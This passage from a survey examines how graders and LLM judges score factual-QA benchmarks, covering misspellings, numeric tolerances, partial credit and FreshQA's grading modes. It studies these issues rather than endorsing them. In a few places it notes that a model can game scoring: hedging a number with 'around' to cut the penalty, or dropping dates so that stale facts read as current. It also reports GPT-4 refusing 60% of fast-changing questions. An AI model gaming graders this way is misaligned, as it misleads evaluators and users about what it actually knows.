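Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied how the order of retrieved passages affects a model's answers. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade responses to questions from three benchmarks that predate SimpleQA: PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Their prompt supplies a list of acceptable answers and copies SimpleQA's typo rule, including the three variants of Chung's name, so SimpleQA's spelling policy now affects some published results on older benchmarks.

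Cuconasu and colleagues also tell the judge not to rely on its own knowledge. This instruction is sensible when the judge disagrees with a reference, but it makes the typo rule harder to apply. To tell whether "Iraq" is a misspelling of "Iran", the judge has to know that Iraq is a country. The difficulty is greatest on PopQA, which includes many little-known people and things, because a judge is less likely to know whether a slightly different name belongs to someone or something else.

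Other prompts don't mention spelling. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on official statistics about Nigeria in five languages. Its judge, Claude Opus 5, has instructions to accept abbreviations and different wording. Wrong entities count as incorrect according to the paper, but the prompt has no rule for misspelled names. The omission has little effect on the Nigerian questions, because only 11 of the 100 have non-numeric answers.

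Names matter more in the benchmark's extension to all 54 African countries, which has 1,331 questions on culture and politics. For each question, Afolabi and colleagues give the judge notes that list variants to accept and plausible answers that the sources contradict. These notes can distinguish two similar names without relying on the judge's own knowledge, but only if the benchmark's builders anticipate the confusion.

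### Should graders accept misspellings?

The argument for accepting misspelled names has three premises:

1. The benchmark measures knowledge of facts.
2. Spelling a name correctly is not part of that knowledge.
3. The grader can tell a misspelled name from a different name.

If all three are true, a grader that rejects a misspelled name makes a strict error, and it should accept the name instead.

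The first premise is true of SimpleQA and FreshQA, which are meant to test factual accuracy. It is false for tasks that depend on the exact string. A program fails if it calls a function by a misspelled name. A clerk who searches a patient database for "Choong" may not find the record for "Chung", or may find another patient's. In these tasks, a correct answer needs the exact spelling, even if a human reader would understand what the model meant.

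The second premise is most convincing for famous people. Someone who writes "Barak Obama" clearly knows who he is. It is less convincing when the name is the only thing the question tests. One SimpleQA question asks for the first and last name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, and the reference answer is "Akiko Kumahira". If a model answers "Akiko Kumahara", the response alone can't show whether it learned the name imperfectly or recalled only "Akiko" and guessed a plausible Japanese surname.

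People and models also misspell names for different reasons. People often mistype names they know. A language model produces text from patterns it learned in training, so a wrong letter in a rare name more likely means that it learned the name poorly. If so, the misspelling is some evidence of how well the model knows the name, and the benchmark's designers have to decide whether partial recall deserves full credit.

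There is little direct evidence for the third premise. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the judge on only two, though they note that this was not a formal study. If the 100 responses marked correct had the same mix of answers as the whole benchmark, about 24 of them named people. Probably few of those names were misspelled, so a judge could handle misspellings badly and still do well on this check.

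A second check in the same paper tested only for grading that was too strict. Another person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The researchers read those 56 and found that 15 were correct, but they don't report whether spelling caused any of the 15 errors. They also don't report checking the 944 answers that the judge accepted, which is where an overly generous typo rule would cause errors. They assumed all 944 were correct when they estimated the benchmark's error rate.

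A judge sees the reference alongside the response, so it may also fill in what a guess is missing and treat a half-remembered name as a small slip. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) observed a more extreme version of this when they used Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, to grade answers to school science questions. They replaced students' answers with fixed strings, including the single word "solution". The judge gave more than 90% of these replacements a failing label, but in some of the remaining cases it overlooked how little the answer contained and reconstructed a correct explanation from the reference. A nearly correct surname gives a judge much more to work with than the word "solution" does.

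Whether to accept a near match depends on the probability *q* that it is a misspelling of the right name. Rejecting it causes a strict error with probability *q*, and accepting it causes a lenient error with probability 1 − *q*. If the two errors are equally bad, accepting is better when *q* is above one half. The probability is close to 1 for "Hyoong Won Choong" and close to 0 for "Iraq" in place of "Iran". For "Akiko Kumahara", it depends on how often the model invents surnames, which the judge can't learn from a single response.

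The argument therefore supports accepting misspellings on benchmarks that test factual knowledge when the name is well known or unlikely to be confused with another. It is much weaker for obscure people. A benchmark that asks about them could store known variants of the correct name, and names easily confused with it, with each question, as Afolabi and colleagues do for their 54-country set.

### Names in speech

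In a spoken test, the speech-recognition software that transcribes the recording can misspell a name the speaker said correctly. A grader that sees only the transcript can't tell this kind of error from a wrong answer. Names are especially prone to it because many appear rarely or never in the software's training data.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) described this problem in *Spoken SQuAD*, an early benchmark for listening comprehension. They converted SQuAD's passages to synthetic speech, then transcribed it with a speech recogniser. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was about 23%. Models received a written question and picked an answer from the transcript. If a model picked the right place but the recogniser had mistranscribed the words there, the answer scored zero on exact match. The paper describes this as very likely, because most of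 the answers are names.

Transcription also removed many answers altogether, so the researchers dropped every question whose answer no longer appeared in the transcript. This left about half of the original training set. On the remaining test questions, five models averaged an exact-match score of 42.0%, compared with 64.4% when they read the original text. Most of that 22-point drop probably comes from the difficulty of understanding a garbled passage, since the filter had already removed many questions with misspelled answers.

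As an alternative, the team proposed scoring the part of the recording that a model selects. The score is the time for which the selected and correct segments overlap, divided by the total time they cover together. If the correct segment runs from 10 to 12 seconds and the model selects 10.5 to 12.5, the segments overlap for 1.5 seconds and together cover 2.5, so the score is 0.6. Spelling in the transcript doesn't affect the score. The method works only when the answer is somewhere in a recording, so it can't grade a chat model that answers from memory.

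Later work confirmed that names are hard to transcribe. *HeySQuAD* (Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues, 2023) had 12 people read SQuAD questions aloud and transcribed the recordings with a small speech recogniser. In a sample of 100 questions, 44 contained proper nouns or technical words, and the recogniser mistranscribed such words in 31 of them. One transcript turned "Wahhabi" into "wad be". Because these errors were in the questions, they don't measure any effect on grading.

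The choice of recogniser makes a large difference. When Wu and colleagues switched to OpenAI's Whisper, the word error rate on their test questions fell from 27.2% to 4.7%. With the new transcripts of the same recordings, the same question-answering model, trained only on written text, scored 92.2% on token F1, up from 77.7%.

Speech recognition of names and codes is still uneven in 2026. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents that handle telephone requests such as rebooking a flight. These calls are full of names, dates and confirmation codes, which the paper calls key entities. One recogniser transcribed almost all of them correctly, while the others got between 59% and 78% right. Across seven systems that relied on such transcripts, accuracy on key entities correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. The sample is small, and the language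 model that reads the transcript also matters, but a booking system can't look up a code with one wrong character.

### EVA-Bench and spoken accuracy

EVA-Bench also checks what the agent says to the caller. An audio model evaluates each of the agent's turns. For most systems, it compares the recording with the text the agent was supposed to speak. It ignores fillers such as "um", "uh" and "so", and small differences in pronunciation that don't change the identity of a name, such as "Ms." and "Miss". It fails the turn if the agent gets any name, date, amount or code wrong, for example by saying "K O L T S S F" for the code "K O L T S F".

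This looks much harsher than SimpleQA's rule, but SimpleQA tests whether a model knows who someone is, while EVA-Bench tests whether a caller hears the right information. A caller who writes down the wrong code can't use it, so the first premise of the argument for accepting misspellings doesn't apply to EVA-Bench.

EVA-Bench is more lenient in a separate check, which measures whether the agent stayed faithful to its instructions and to the data it retrieved. For systems that produce speech directly, the judge in this check reads a transcript of the agent's audio. The judge is instructed that a single changed character in a long code usually comes from speech synthesis or transcription, and that such errors should be left to the audio check. The same one-character difference can therefore fail an agent on spoken accuracy without changing its faithfulness score.

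Bogavelli and colleagues also report how much the strictness of the audio check affects the results. An agent passes the check if at least 95% of its turns are correct, so in a conversation with fewer than 20 graded turns, one bad turn means failure. To pass on accuracy overall, it must also complete the task and stay faithful to its instructions. The table shows the share of conversations that passed all three checks when the researchers changed only the 95% requirement. Cascade systems chain a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, while speech-to-speech systems process audio directly.

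| Share of turns that must be correct | Cascade | Speech-to-speech |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.2% | 31.4% |
| 80% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| 95% | 30.5% | 30.9% |

Under the most lenient requirement, cascade systems lead speech-to-speech systems by almost six points. At 95% they trail by 0.4 points, which is too small a gap to establish that speech-to-speech systems are better. The results cover every kind of key entity and some other serious wording errors, so they don't show how much of the change comes from names.

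The audio judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the reference labels on 89.1% of 147 development examples. The researchers inspected a sample of its verdicts and found that it had marked some turns as failures even though the agent had spoken correctly. Most of these errors came from faulty logs of what the agent had meant to say, often near an interruption.

### Experiments with altered answers

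The most direct way to test a spelling rule is to misspell the names in correct responses and count how many verdicts change. Several experiments come close to this.

When Deng and colleagues added random typos to students' science answers, their LLM judge's accuracy against human grades fell measurably. Simulated text-scanning errors also lowered accuracy, while adding hyphens or paraphrasing the answer had little effect. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy the most, perhaps because some of the replacements changed the meaning or made the sentence ungrammatical. The experiment shows that misspellings can affect an LLM judge's grades, but the typos could fall anywhere in the answer, and a typo in an ordinary word is usually easier to interpret than one in an unfamiliar surname.

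*BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges by damaging answers in five ways: cutting sentences from the end, reordering sentences, changing numbers, removing names and other capitalised words, and repeating sentences as padding. Removing names tests whether a judge notices missing information. None of the five misspells a name or replaces it with a similar one.

*Judging Against the Reference* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the stored reference with a different answer. In one condition, they put the same replacement in the response, so a judge that followed its instructions should have accepted it. The judges often rejected it, and accuracy fell especially sharply in this condition. Even strong models such as GPT-4o were affected. Accuracy also fell more when the replacement conflicted more with the judge's probable knowledge, for example when the reference for a question about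 the best goalkeeper named someone who never played football.

This result suggests that a judge's verdict on a name depends partly on its prior information about the answer, even when the reference answer is enough to grade the name. That information could help it tell "Iraq" from "Iran", but would help less with obscure people, about whom it has little. The experiment used completely different answers, though, so it doesn't test how judges treat small changes in spelling. The same limit applies to a test of wrong names on LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations.

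None of these experiments isolates the effect of misspelled names on a benchmark score, and no published experiment appears to do so. A rough calculation suggests that the effect on SimpleQA is small. If GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 38.2% also held for the 24.1% of questions whose answers are people, about 9.2% of all its responses would be correct names of people. If GPT-4o misspelled one in twenty of those names, a judge that rejected every misspelling would lower its score by just under half a percentage point.

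The one-in-twenty rate is an assumption, and the effect would grow in proportion to it. The effect would also be larger on a benchmark with mostly names as answers, or one that grades transcripts of speech. To measure it, researchers could write five versions of each of several hundred reference answers: a typing error, a transliteration, a partial name, a garbled name and a similar wrong name. They could then grade every version with and without a typo rule, and count how many errors of strict grading the rule prevents and how many wrong names it accepts.

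## Near misses in number, detail and completeness

A near miss makes a slightly different claim from the reference answer, whereas a misspelled name can still identify the right person. The grader has to decide whether the difference matters. For example, the response may give a number that is slightly off, a country when the reference answer is a city, or only some of the items the question asks for.

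### Numbers that are slightly off

A grader must decide how much error to allow in a numerical answer. SimpleQA required every number to be correct "to the last significant figure" of the reference answer, so the tolerance depended on how precisely the question's writer had stated that answer. If the reference is 8,282, a response of 8,283 fails. If the writer had rounded the reference to 8,300, both 8,282 and 8,283 would pass.

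Trailing zeros also make the rule ambiguous. One question asks how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913, and the reference is 200. A model answered that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour. That is correct if "200" has one significant figure, because 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if it has three.

This response comes from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the benchmark with 1,000 questions. The Google team had SimpleQA's judge grade each response ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the responses whose verdicts varied most. Approximate numbers were one recurring problem.

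Haas and colleagues dropped the general rule and wrote an acceptable range into each numerical reference. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served around the world in 2019. The reference, 8,282, now comes with a range of 8,199 to 8,365. A response of 8,333 is 0.6% too high, so it was incorrect under the old rule and is correct under the new one. The width of the range depends on the quantity:

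| Margin | Typical answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact match) | Counts up to 50, fixed values, mathematical constants | 89 |
| About 1% | Mostly 51 to 10,000: lengths, areas, votes, coordinates | 84 |
| About 5% | Mostly above 10,000: large populations, national budgets | 12 |
| Excluded | Codes and data errors | 16 |

On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, from 56.5 to 58.4. Gemini attempted almost every question, so the gain amounts to about 20 more correct answers. Only 96 questions are in the categories with a 1% or 5% margin, which suggests the change affected about a fifth of them. Haas and colleagues report this comparison only for Gemini, so other models may have gained more or less.

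Choosing a range for each question still leaves hard cases. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and the 5% range runs from about 2.01 to 2.22 million. A model answered 2,111,532, and few people would reject an answer only 46 too low. But the range would also accept an answer 100,000 too low, despite the word "exact". A wide range is defensible where reputable sources disagree, and Haas and colleagues had already removed questions whose sources differed by more than 5%. For this question, though, rewording would be better.

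Percentage margins also work poorly for some quantities, such as coordinates. The longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is 33.7738 degrees, and a 1% margin would accept a point about 36 km away. Coordinates are in the 1% category, but the range stored for this question spans less than 5 km.

Hedging a number can also change its grade. If the reference is 120k with a range of 118k to 122k, the judge must mark "100k" incorrect but "around 100k" not attempted. An incorrect answer lowers the F-score more than an unattempted one, so a model that is unsure of a number can reduce the possible penalty by adding "around".

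### One tolerance for every question

*SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) takes the simpler approach of allowing a 5% error on every numerical answer. The benchmark plants a statistical pattern in a public data table and asks a model to find it. For example, a question may ask which column has a "sweet spot" for the outcome, and at what value. Some tolerance is necessary because the reference is itself an estimate, which a program makes by fitting two smooth curves to the data and averaging the locations of their peaks.

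A uniform percentage tolerance is simple and prevents a benchmark's builders from adjusting it for each question, but it works badly when zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about charts, also allows a 5% error but requires years to match exactly. If the 5% tolerance applied to years, a grader would accept any year from 1909 to 2109 when the reference is 2009. Near zero, a percentage tolerance becomes too strict, since 5% of 1 °C is only 0.05 °C. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on data about the Earth's climate and surface, avoids this by using the largest of three tolerances: a fixed amount, a percentage of the reference, and a minimum set for that kind of value.

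The right tolerance depends on why correct answers differ. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, bases its tolerances on how much results vary between reasonable methods. One question is how many cells remain after filtering. The reference answer is 1,374,915, and the tolerance is 50 cells, which covers small differences in the order of the steps. A 5% tolerance would allow an error of almost 69,000 cells.

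*MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests calculations in medical physics, measures how much small differences in rounding can affect each type of problem:

1. The researchers took 300 problems of one type and difficulty level and changed the decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%.
2. They did this 20 times for each problem and recorded the largest change in its answer.
3. They took the 99th percentile of those changes, so that it covered all but the most sensitive 1% of problems, and added an allowance for rounding the final answer.
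4. They chose the smallest tolerance that covered the total from a list of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.

The resulting tolerance was 1% for most problem types, 0.5% for calibrating radiotherapy beams and 2% for radioactive decay. Even with these tolerances, the grader accepts some answers that contain real mistakes. The researchers worked out the answers that 97 known kinds of error would produce and checked how often the grader rejected them. In one level of beam-calibration problems, it never rejected answers that left out the correction for polarity or for the electrometer, the instrument that reads the charge. Leaving out either correction breaks the calibration protocol but changes the answer too little to fall outside the tolerance. It's impossible to tell from the final number alone whether a small error came from rounding or from a skipped step.

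Some benchmarks allow no margin of error unless the question specifies one. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, rejects 0.12 when the reference is 0.125. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a Databricks benchmark built on old US Treasury bulletins, requires strictly correct answers because financial work needs that precision. Strictness is easier to defend here than on SimpleQA because a model with the documents and a calculator can get the exact figure. A model answering from memory may give a close figure but get the last digit wrong.

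Tolerance affects some systems' scores far more than others. *WirelessBench* (2026) compared its usual tolerances with a tolerance of 0.1% on questions about wireless networks. The tighter tolerance cut GPT-4o's score from 68.0% to 51.8%, but an agent that checked its calculations with software tools fell only from 84.6% to 79.1%. The gap between them grew from 17 points to 27. The GPT-4o answers marked wrong under the tighter tolerance include both slightly imprecise results and errors of unit or magnitude, which would be much more dangerous in a real network.

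### Answers with too little detail

When a response is less specific than the reference, the grader must decide how much detail the question requires. A country doesn't answer "Which city was she born in?", but it might be enough for "Where was she born?"

Wei and colleagues tried to make clear how specific an answer must be when they wrote SimpleQA's questions. They required "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Their example of a bad question is "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would answer it. Under SimpleQA's definitions, an answer that is true but too general should count as not attempted, since it doesn't contradict the reference. If a model answers "California" when asked which city OpenAI is headquartered in, it gets no credit but avoids the larger penalty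 for an incorrect answer.

Sometimes the reference has more detail than the question requires. In one example from the SimpleQA Verified prompt, the question is in which episode two *Grey's Anatomy* characters legally married, and the reference gives the season, episode number and title. The judge accepts either the numbers or the title. Haas and colleagues also corrected date references that were more or less precise than their questions required.

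Careful wording doesn't remove every difficulty. Another question asks which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree, and the reference answer is "University of Massachusetts Amherst". Suppose a model answers "University of Massachusetts". That is the name of a system with several campuses, but people also use it for the Amherst campus. Rejecting the answer may penalise a common short name, while accepting it may credit a model that doesn't know which campus he attended.

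*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) proposes storing several correct answers for each question, ordered from most to least specific. A response that matches any of them counts as accurate. A separate informativeness score is exp(−λ(*i* − 1)), where *i* is the position of the most specific answer it matches and λ sets how quickly credit falls. If the stored answers are "Honolulu", "Hawaii" and "United States", they earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37 with λ at 0.5, and 1, 0.37 and 0.14 with λ at 1. This separates a vague answer from a false one, but the researcher has to choose λ, and someone has to write the less specific answers.

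### The LoCoMo audit

A grader that is too generous about missing detail can give credit to responses that contain almost no information. The clearest evidence comes from *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026), which reported a test of both the judge and the reference answers in LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations.

The auditors have a commercial interest in the result. Penfield says it works on its own memory project, and the software directory G2 has a *Penfield Memory* page listing a product with a free trial and a "Pro" plan. Competitors advertise their LoCoMo scores. But the auditors published their scripts and all the reference errors they found, so others can check the work.

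In one test, GPT-4o-mini graded deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions, using the prompts and settings from published evaluations. It rejected about 89% of the answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the right topic and left out every specific detail. If the reference answer were "a shell necklace", a vague answer might be "something she got on holiday".

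The judge's instructions may explain much of this. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) includes a LoCoMo prompt that instructs the judge to grade generously and accept any answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference. Answers about dates must refer to the same date or time period. A judge that followed this prompt would accept most vague answers and reject most wrong dates, which is the pattern the auditors found. If the auditors used the same wording, the grading rule is the main problem, and a stricter prompt might fix much of it.

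The 62.81% is the judge's error rate on vague wrong answers, not the amount by which LoCoMo scores are inflated. If 10% of a system's responses were vague in this way, the judge would add about six points to its score. The auditors argue that score differences smaller than 63% can't be interpreted, but this treats the error rate on one kind of wrong answer as the margin of error on the whole score. Their argument that the judge rewards weak retrieval is more convincing, because a system that finds the right conversation but misses the detail will produce more of these vague answers than one that either finds the detail or responds that it can't.

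Judges make fewer errors on ordinary responses. *EverMemOS* (2026) had five people check each of 25 LoCoMo answers, and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched theirs 98.4% of the time. That sample is small and may have contained few vague answers. *MemLens* (2026) compared an LLM judge with fixed rules on 12,234 responses from a different memory benchmark. In 5.4% of the comparisons, the judge accepted a response that the rules rejected, and in 1.0% the reverse happened. However, all of these questions had answers that a program could check, which leave less room for vagueness than LoCoMo's answers do.

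The auditors also found that 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers (6.4%) were wrong. A separate check by three annotators in *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar error rate, with 19 errors in 314 questions (6.1%). In 24 of the auditors' 99 cases, the reference attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. In another, someone mentions "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the reference gives the date of the Sunday.

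In one of the errors, the reference names a car as a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation calls it only "this beauty" and the picture caption says "a red sports car". The model name appears only in a search term that an annotator used to find the photo. A strict judge would reject the answer "a red sports car", even though a system could not have known anything more specific. If researchers tightened the judge's prompt without correcting the references, they would prevent many lenient errors but add some strict ones.

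The auditors calculate that errors in the reference answers would limit even a perfect system to a score of about 93.6%. This assumes that the judge rejects every correct answer that conflicts with a wrong reference, but their test suggests that it would accept some of them.

### Incomplete lists

When a response gives only part of a list, the grader must decide whether the question asks for every item and whether the response is presented as complete. The SimpleQA Verified prompt includes a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The response "Malia", which implies that there are no other children, is graded incorrect. A response that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child is graded not attempted. The prompt's explanation of "incorrect" mentions only statements that contradict the reference, so the judge has to infer this distinction from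 the examples.

A list is harder to grade when the reference, rather than the response, is incomplete. Wei and colleagues found a question about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, a fair in Vancouver. The car was there in both 2014 and 2015. If the reference gives only one year, a response with both is more complete, but to a judge it looks like a correct answer with a false one added. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in a question that asked for both the source and the end of a river, where the reference gave only the end.

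SleuthBench avoids some of this ambiguity by stating how many items an answer should contain. In one type of question, a model must identify a given number of altered rows in a table. An incomplete list gets the verdict "partial". This is informative but imprecise, because a response with nine of ten rows and a response with only one can both be partial. Reporting the share of rows found would distinguish them, but wrong rows would need a penalty. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by listing the whole table.

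### Partial credit or a binary verdict

Partial credit separates partly correct responses from entirely wrong ones, a distinction that binary grading loses. In SleuthBench, Jia and colleagues mark a response partial if it finds the right column in a table but puts the peak at the wrong value. If the question asks only for a number, they mark any number outside the tolerance incorrect. Their reported accuracy counts only fully correct responses, but they also publish the number of responses with each label.

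Those counts show how much accuracy can depend on the weight of a partial answer. The table gives accuracy recalculated at three possible weights for the top three models when they had an extra tool that summarised the data.

| Model | Correct | Partial | Incorrect | Partial worth 0 | Partial worth 0.5 | Partial worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 118 | 6 | 16 | 84.3% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
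| Claude Fable 5 | 115 | 10 | 15 | 82.1% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 | 9 | 16 | 82.1% | 85.4% | 88.6% |

Fable 5 overtakes Terra once a partial answer is worth more than 0.75. The models are only a few questions apart, so these results don't establish that either is better. Nothing in the benchmark justifies choosing a weight of 0.5 over 0.8. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* uses 0.5 for partially correct answers, and Penfield, in *Proposal*, suggests giving 0.10 to a memory system that says it doesn't know something it was told. Neither weight is based on a measurement of how useful such answers are.

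Graders also disagree more about the label "partially correct". For *A-TMA* (2026), a person checked an LLM judge's labels on 100 responses from memory benchmarks. With three labels, the person and the judge agreed on 80% of responses, and Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.70. Combining "correct" and "partially correct" raised agreement to 93% and kappa to 0.85. Many of the disagreements involved relative dates or answers that named the right thing but left out a necessary qualification.

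The improvement depends on which labels the researchers combine. Thirteen of the 20 disagreements were between "correct" and "partially correct", so they disappeared when both labels counted as acceptable. All thirteen would have remained if partial answers had counted as wrong, as they do when SleuthBench calculates accuracy. A binary verdict is therefore more reliable only if it doesn't require graders to make the distinction they find difficult.

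People have trouble with this distinction too. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a student-advice chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for correctness, and they often split between 1 and 2. Their kappa for correctness was 0.52, compared with 0.85 for whether the answers were grounded in the source documents. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an extreme case from chemistry exams, where an LLM judge and a human grader had a kappa of −0.385 on a criterion for partial explanations. This is worse than chance, because the judge tended to give credit where the human did not.

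In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian memory benchmark with 1,543 questions, the judge DeepSeek-R1 labelled 30 wrong answers as merely incomplete. These mistakes don't affect the result under a binary verdict that scores incomplete answers zero, but at half credit they would add about one percentage point. FactForm's labels for less specific and partial answers were similarly unstable, so its designers gave them scores fairly close to full credit, at 0.85 and 0.6. Changing these hand-picked scores barely affected FactForm's error rate.

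A formula can give partial credit without relying on a judge's opinion. TerraBench gives full credit to a number within the tolerance, half credit at twice the tolerance and a quarter at three times. The same response always gets the same score, although how fast credit falls is still a choice. For answers in words, it is safer to use a binary verdict for the main score, state whether partial answers count as correct, and publish the count of each label so that readers can apply other weights.

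## Filler, extra claims, hedges and several answers at once

Chat models often surround an answer with background, warnings and offers of help, and sometimes they name several possible answers. When a response contains the reference answer along with other text, the grader has to decide which of that text affects the verdict.

### Six kinds of extra text

| Kind | Example | Can it change whether the response answers the question? |
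|---|---|---|
| Filler | "Happy to help! Let me know if you have other questions." | No |
| True addition | "He is a Dutch racing driver", after naming Max Verstappen as Formula 1 champion | No |
| False addition | A 2014 title that Verstappen didn't win | No |
| Contradiction | A share price "above $200", then a price of $120 | Yes |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure and would have to double check" | Sometimes |
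| List of candidates | "Canberra or Sydney" as the capital of Australia | Yes, unless the response settles on one |

One way to tell these apart is to delete the extra text and check whether a reader would get a different answer. The reader still learns that Verstappen is the champion if the details of his career are removed. The full response about the shares leaves the reader unsure, but it becomes a plain yes once the second price is deleted.

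Hedged responses differ in how firmly they commit to an answer. Asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model might reply that most people would say Malia and Sasha but that it would have to check. SimpleQA's instructions accept this response because it still gives the names. Haas and colleagues quote a less committal response to a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, but the model wrote that he had been there a very long time and that the show gives no precise number. SimpleQA's judge was inconsistent about whether responses like this attempted an answer.

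Extra claims can lead to conflicting verdicts even when they don't change the answer. In another question, a model was asked who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. It correctly named Sri Prakasa, then added that he served until May 1950 and that the period in the question fell within his term. Haas and colleagues list this among the patterns that produced conflicting verdicts, probably because the added end date differs from the one in the question.

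Some researchers tell graders to ignore extra information. The annotation guide in *SMILE* (2025) rates a response as clearly correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also includes information that may be false. Its example is a question about the brand of soda in a picture. The response names Coca-Cola and adds that it is the world's most popular soda and comes in over 60 flavours. The annotator doesn't have to check those two added claims.

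### FreshQA's relaxed and strict modes

Vu and colleagues graded each FreshQA response in two modes, *relaxed* and *strict*. Both require a confident, definitive answer, or one that a reader can obviously infer, and the main answer must be correct by itself. Additional information must not contradict that answer or change how a reader would understand it. Strict mode also requires every fact in the response to be accurate and up to date, which relaxed mode does not.

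One question asks who won the latest Formula 1 world championship. The model answered that Max Verstappen won it in 2022, which was correct at the time of grading, and then described his career at length. The description makes several false claims, including that he won the European Formula Three Championship in 2014. The response is correct in relaxed mode and incorrect in strict mode.

The other worked examples show that strict mode also rejects some responses with no false claims in them.

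| Question | Response | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first scored 100 international football goals? | Ali Daei, as of September 2021 | Correct | Correct |
| How many member nations does the UN have? | 193, as of September 2021 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Which language has the third most native speakers? | A bare list: Mandarin, Spanish, English | Correct | Incorrect |
| Is Tesla's share price above $200? | Yes, and the price is $120 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
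| When did Lionel Messi win his second World Cup? | The premise is false, and he has never won one | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The UN had 193 members, but the response leaves open whether the number had changed since 2021. The same disclaimer doesn't harm the answer about Ali Daei, because nobody can later become the first player to score 100 goals. The list of languages fails strict mode because it doesn't identify which one is the answer.

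The Messi response is harder to grade in relaxed mode. The model correctly rejected the question's premise, since Messi had won only one World Cup, but then said he had won none, which the researchers judged would mislead the reader. So even in relaxed mode, a grader has to decide whether an added false claim misleads the reader about the answer. Verstappen's extra title, for example, doesn't. Two of the researchers independently graded the same 100 responses and agreed on 99% of relaxed verdicts and 96% of strict ones.

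### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

In April 2023, the choice of grading mode reversed the order of OpenAI's two best-known models. On the 500 test questions, GPT-4 led ChatGPT (which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo) by 46.4% to 41.4% in relaxed mode. When the same responses were graded in strict mode, GPT-4 trailed by 28.6% to 32.0%.

Converting the published percentages into numbers of responses shows where each model lost credit. FreshQA groups its questions by how often the answer changes and puts questions with false premises in a separate group.

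| Question type | GPT-4 relaxed | GPT-4 strict | Lost | ChatGPT relaxed | ChatGPT strict | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes within a year | 18 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Answer changes over several years | 44 | 5 | 39 | 41 | 20 | 21 |
| Answer never changes | 87 | 81 | 6 | 84 | 78 | 6 |
| False premise | 83 | 42 | 41 | 69 | 53 | 16 |
| All | 232 | 143 | 89 | 207 | 160 | 47 |

Almost all of GPT-4's extra losses came from slow-changing facts and false premises. Vu and colleagues attribute the drop for both models mainly to outdated answers, which often began with a disclaimer about a knowledge cutoff in September 2021. The UN answer is an example involving a slow-changing fact. The same disclaimer can also get an answer to a false-premise question marked wrong. One such question was how much Elon Musk paid for the games company Activision Blizzard, which he never bought.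 A model answered that he had not bought it as of September 2021 and that it couldn't say what happened later. The researchers' automatic strict grader marked this incorrect because of the disclaimer.

The paper also reports that the models often refused to answer. GPT-4 refused 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. But refusals lower a model's score in both modes, so they can't explain why it scores worse in one than in the other.

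GPT-4 probably fell behind ChatGPT under strict grading because it attached more disclaimers to answers that might have changed, not because it invented more facts. If GPT-4 were more prone to invention in general, it should also have lost more credit on facts that never change, but both models lost credit for six responses in that category. Vu and colleagues don't report how many losses came from disclaimers and how many from false claims, so this explanation can't be confirmed.

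Readers need a current answer, and a disclaimer leaves them to check whether the answer still holds. But penalizing disclaimers also rewards a model for presenting old information as current, as long as the fact hasn't changed. A model trained in 2021 would have passed strict mode if it had answered "193" and left out the date, although it had no more information about the current membership.

Both leads are small for a test of 500 questions, and either might have disappeared with a different set of questions. But GPT-4 lost 17.8 points between the modes and ChatGPT lost 9.4, a difference too large to be due to chance.

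### Other changes between the modes

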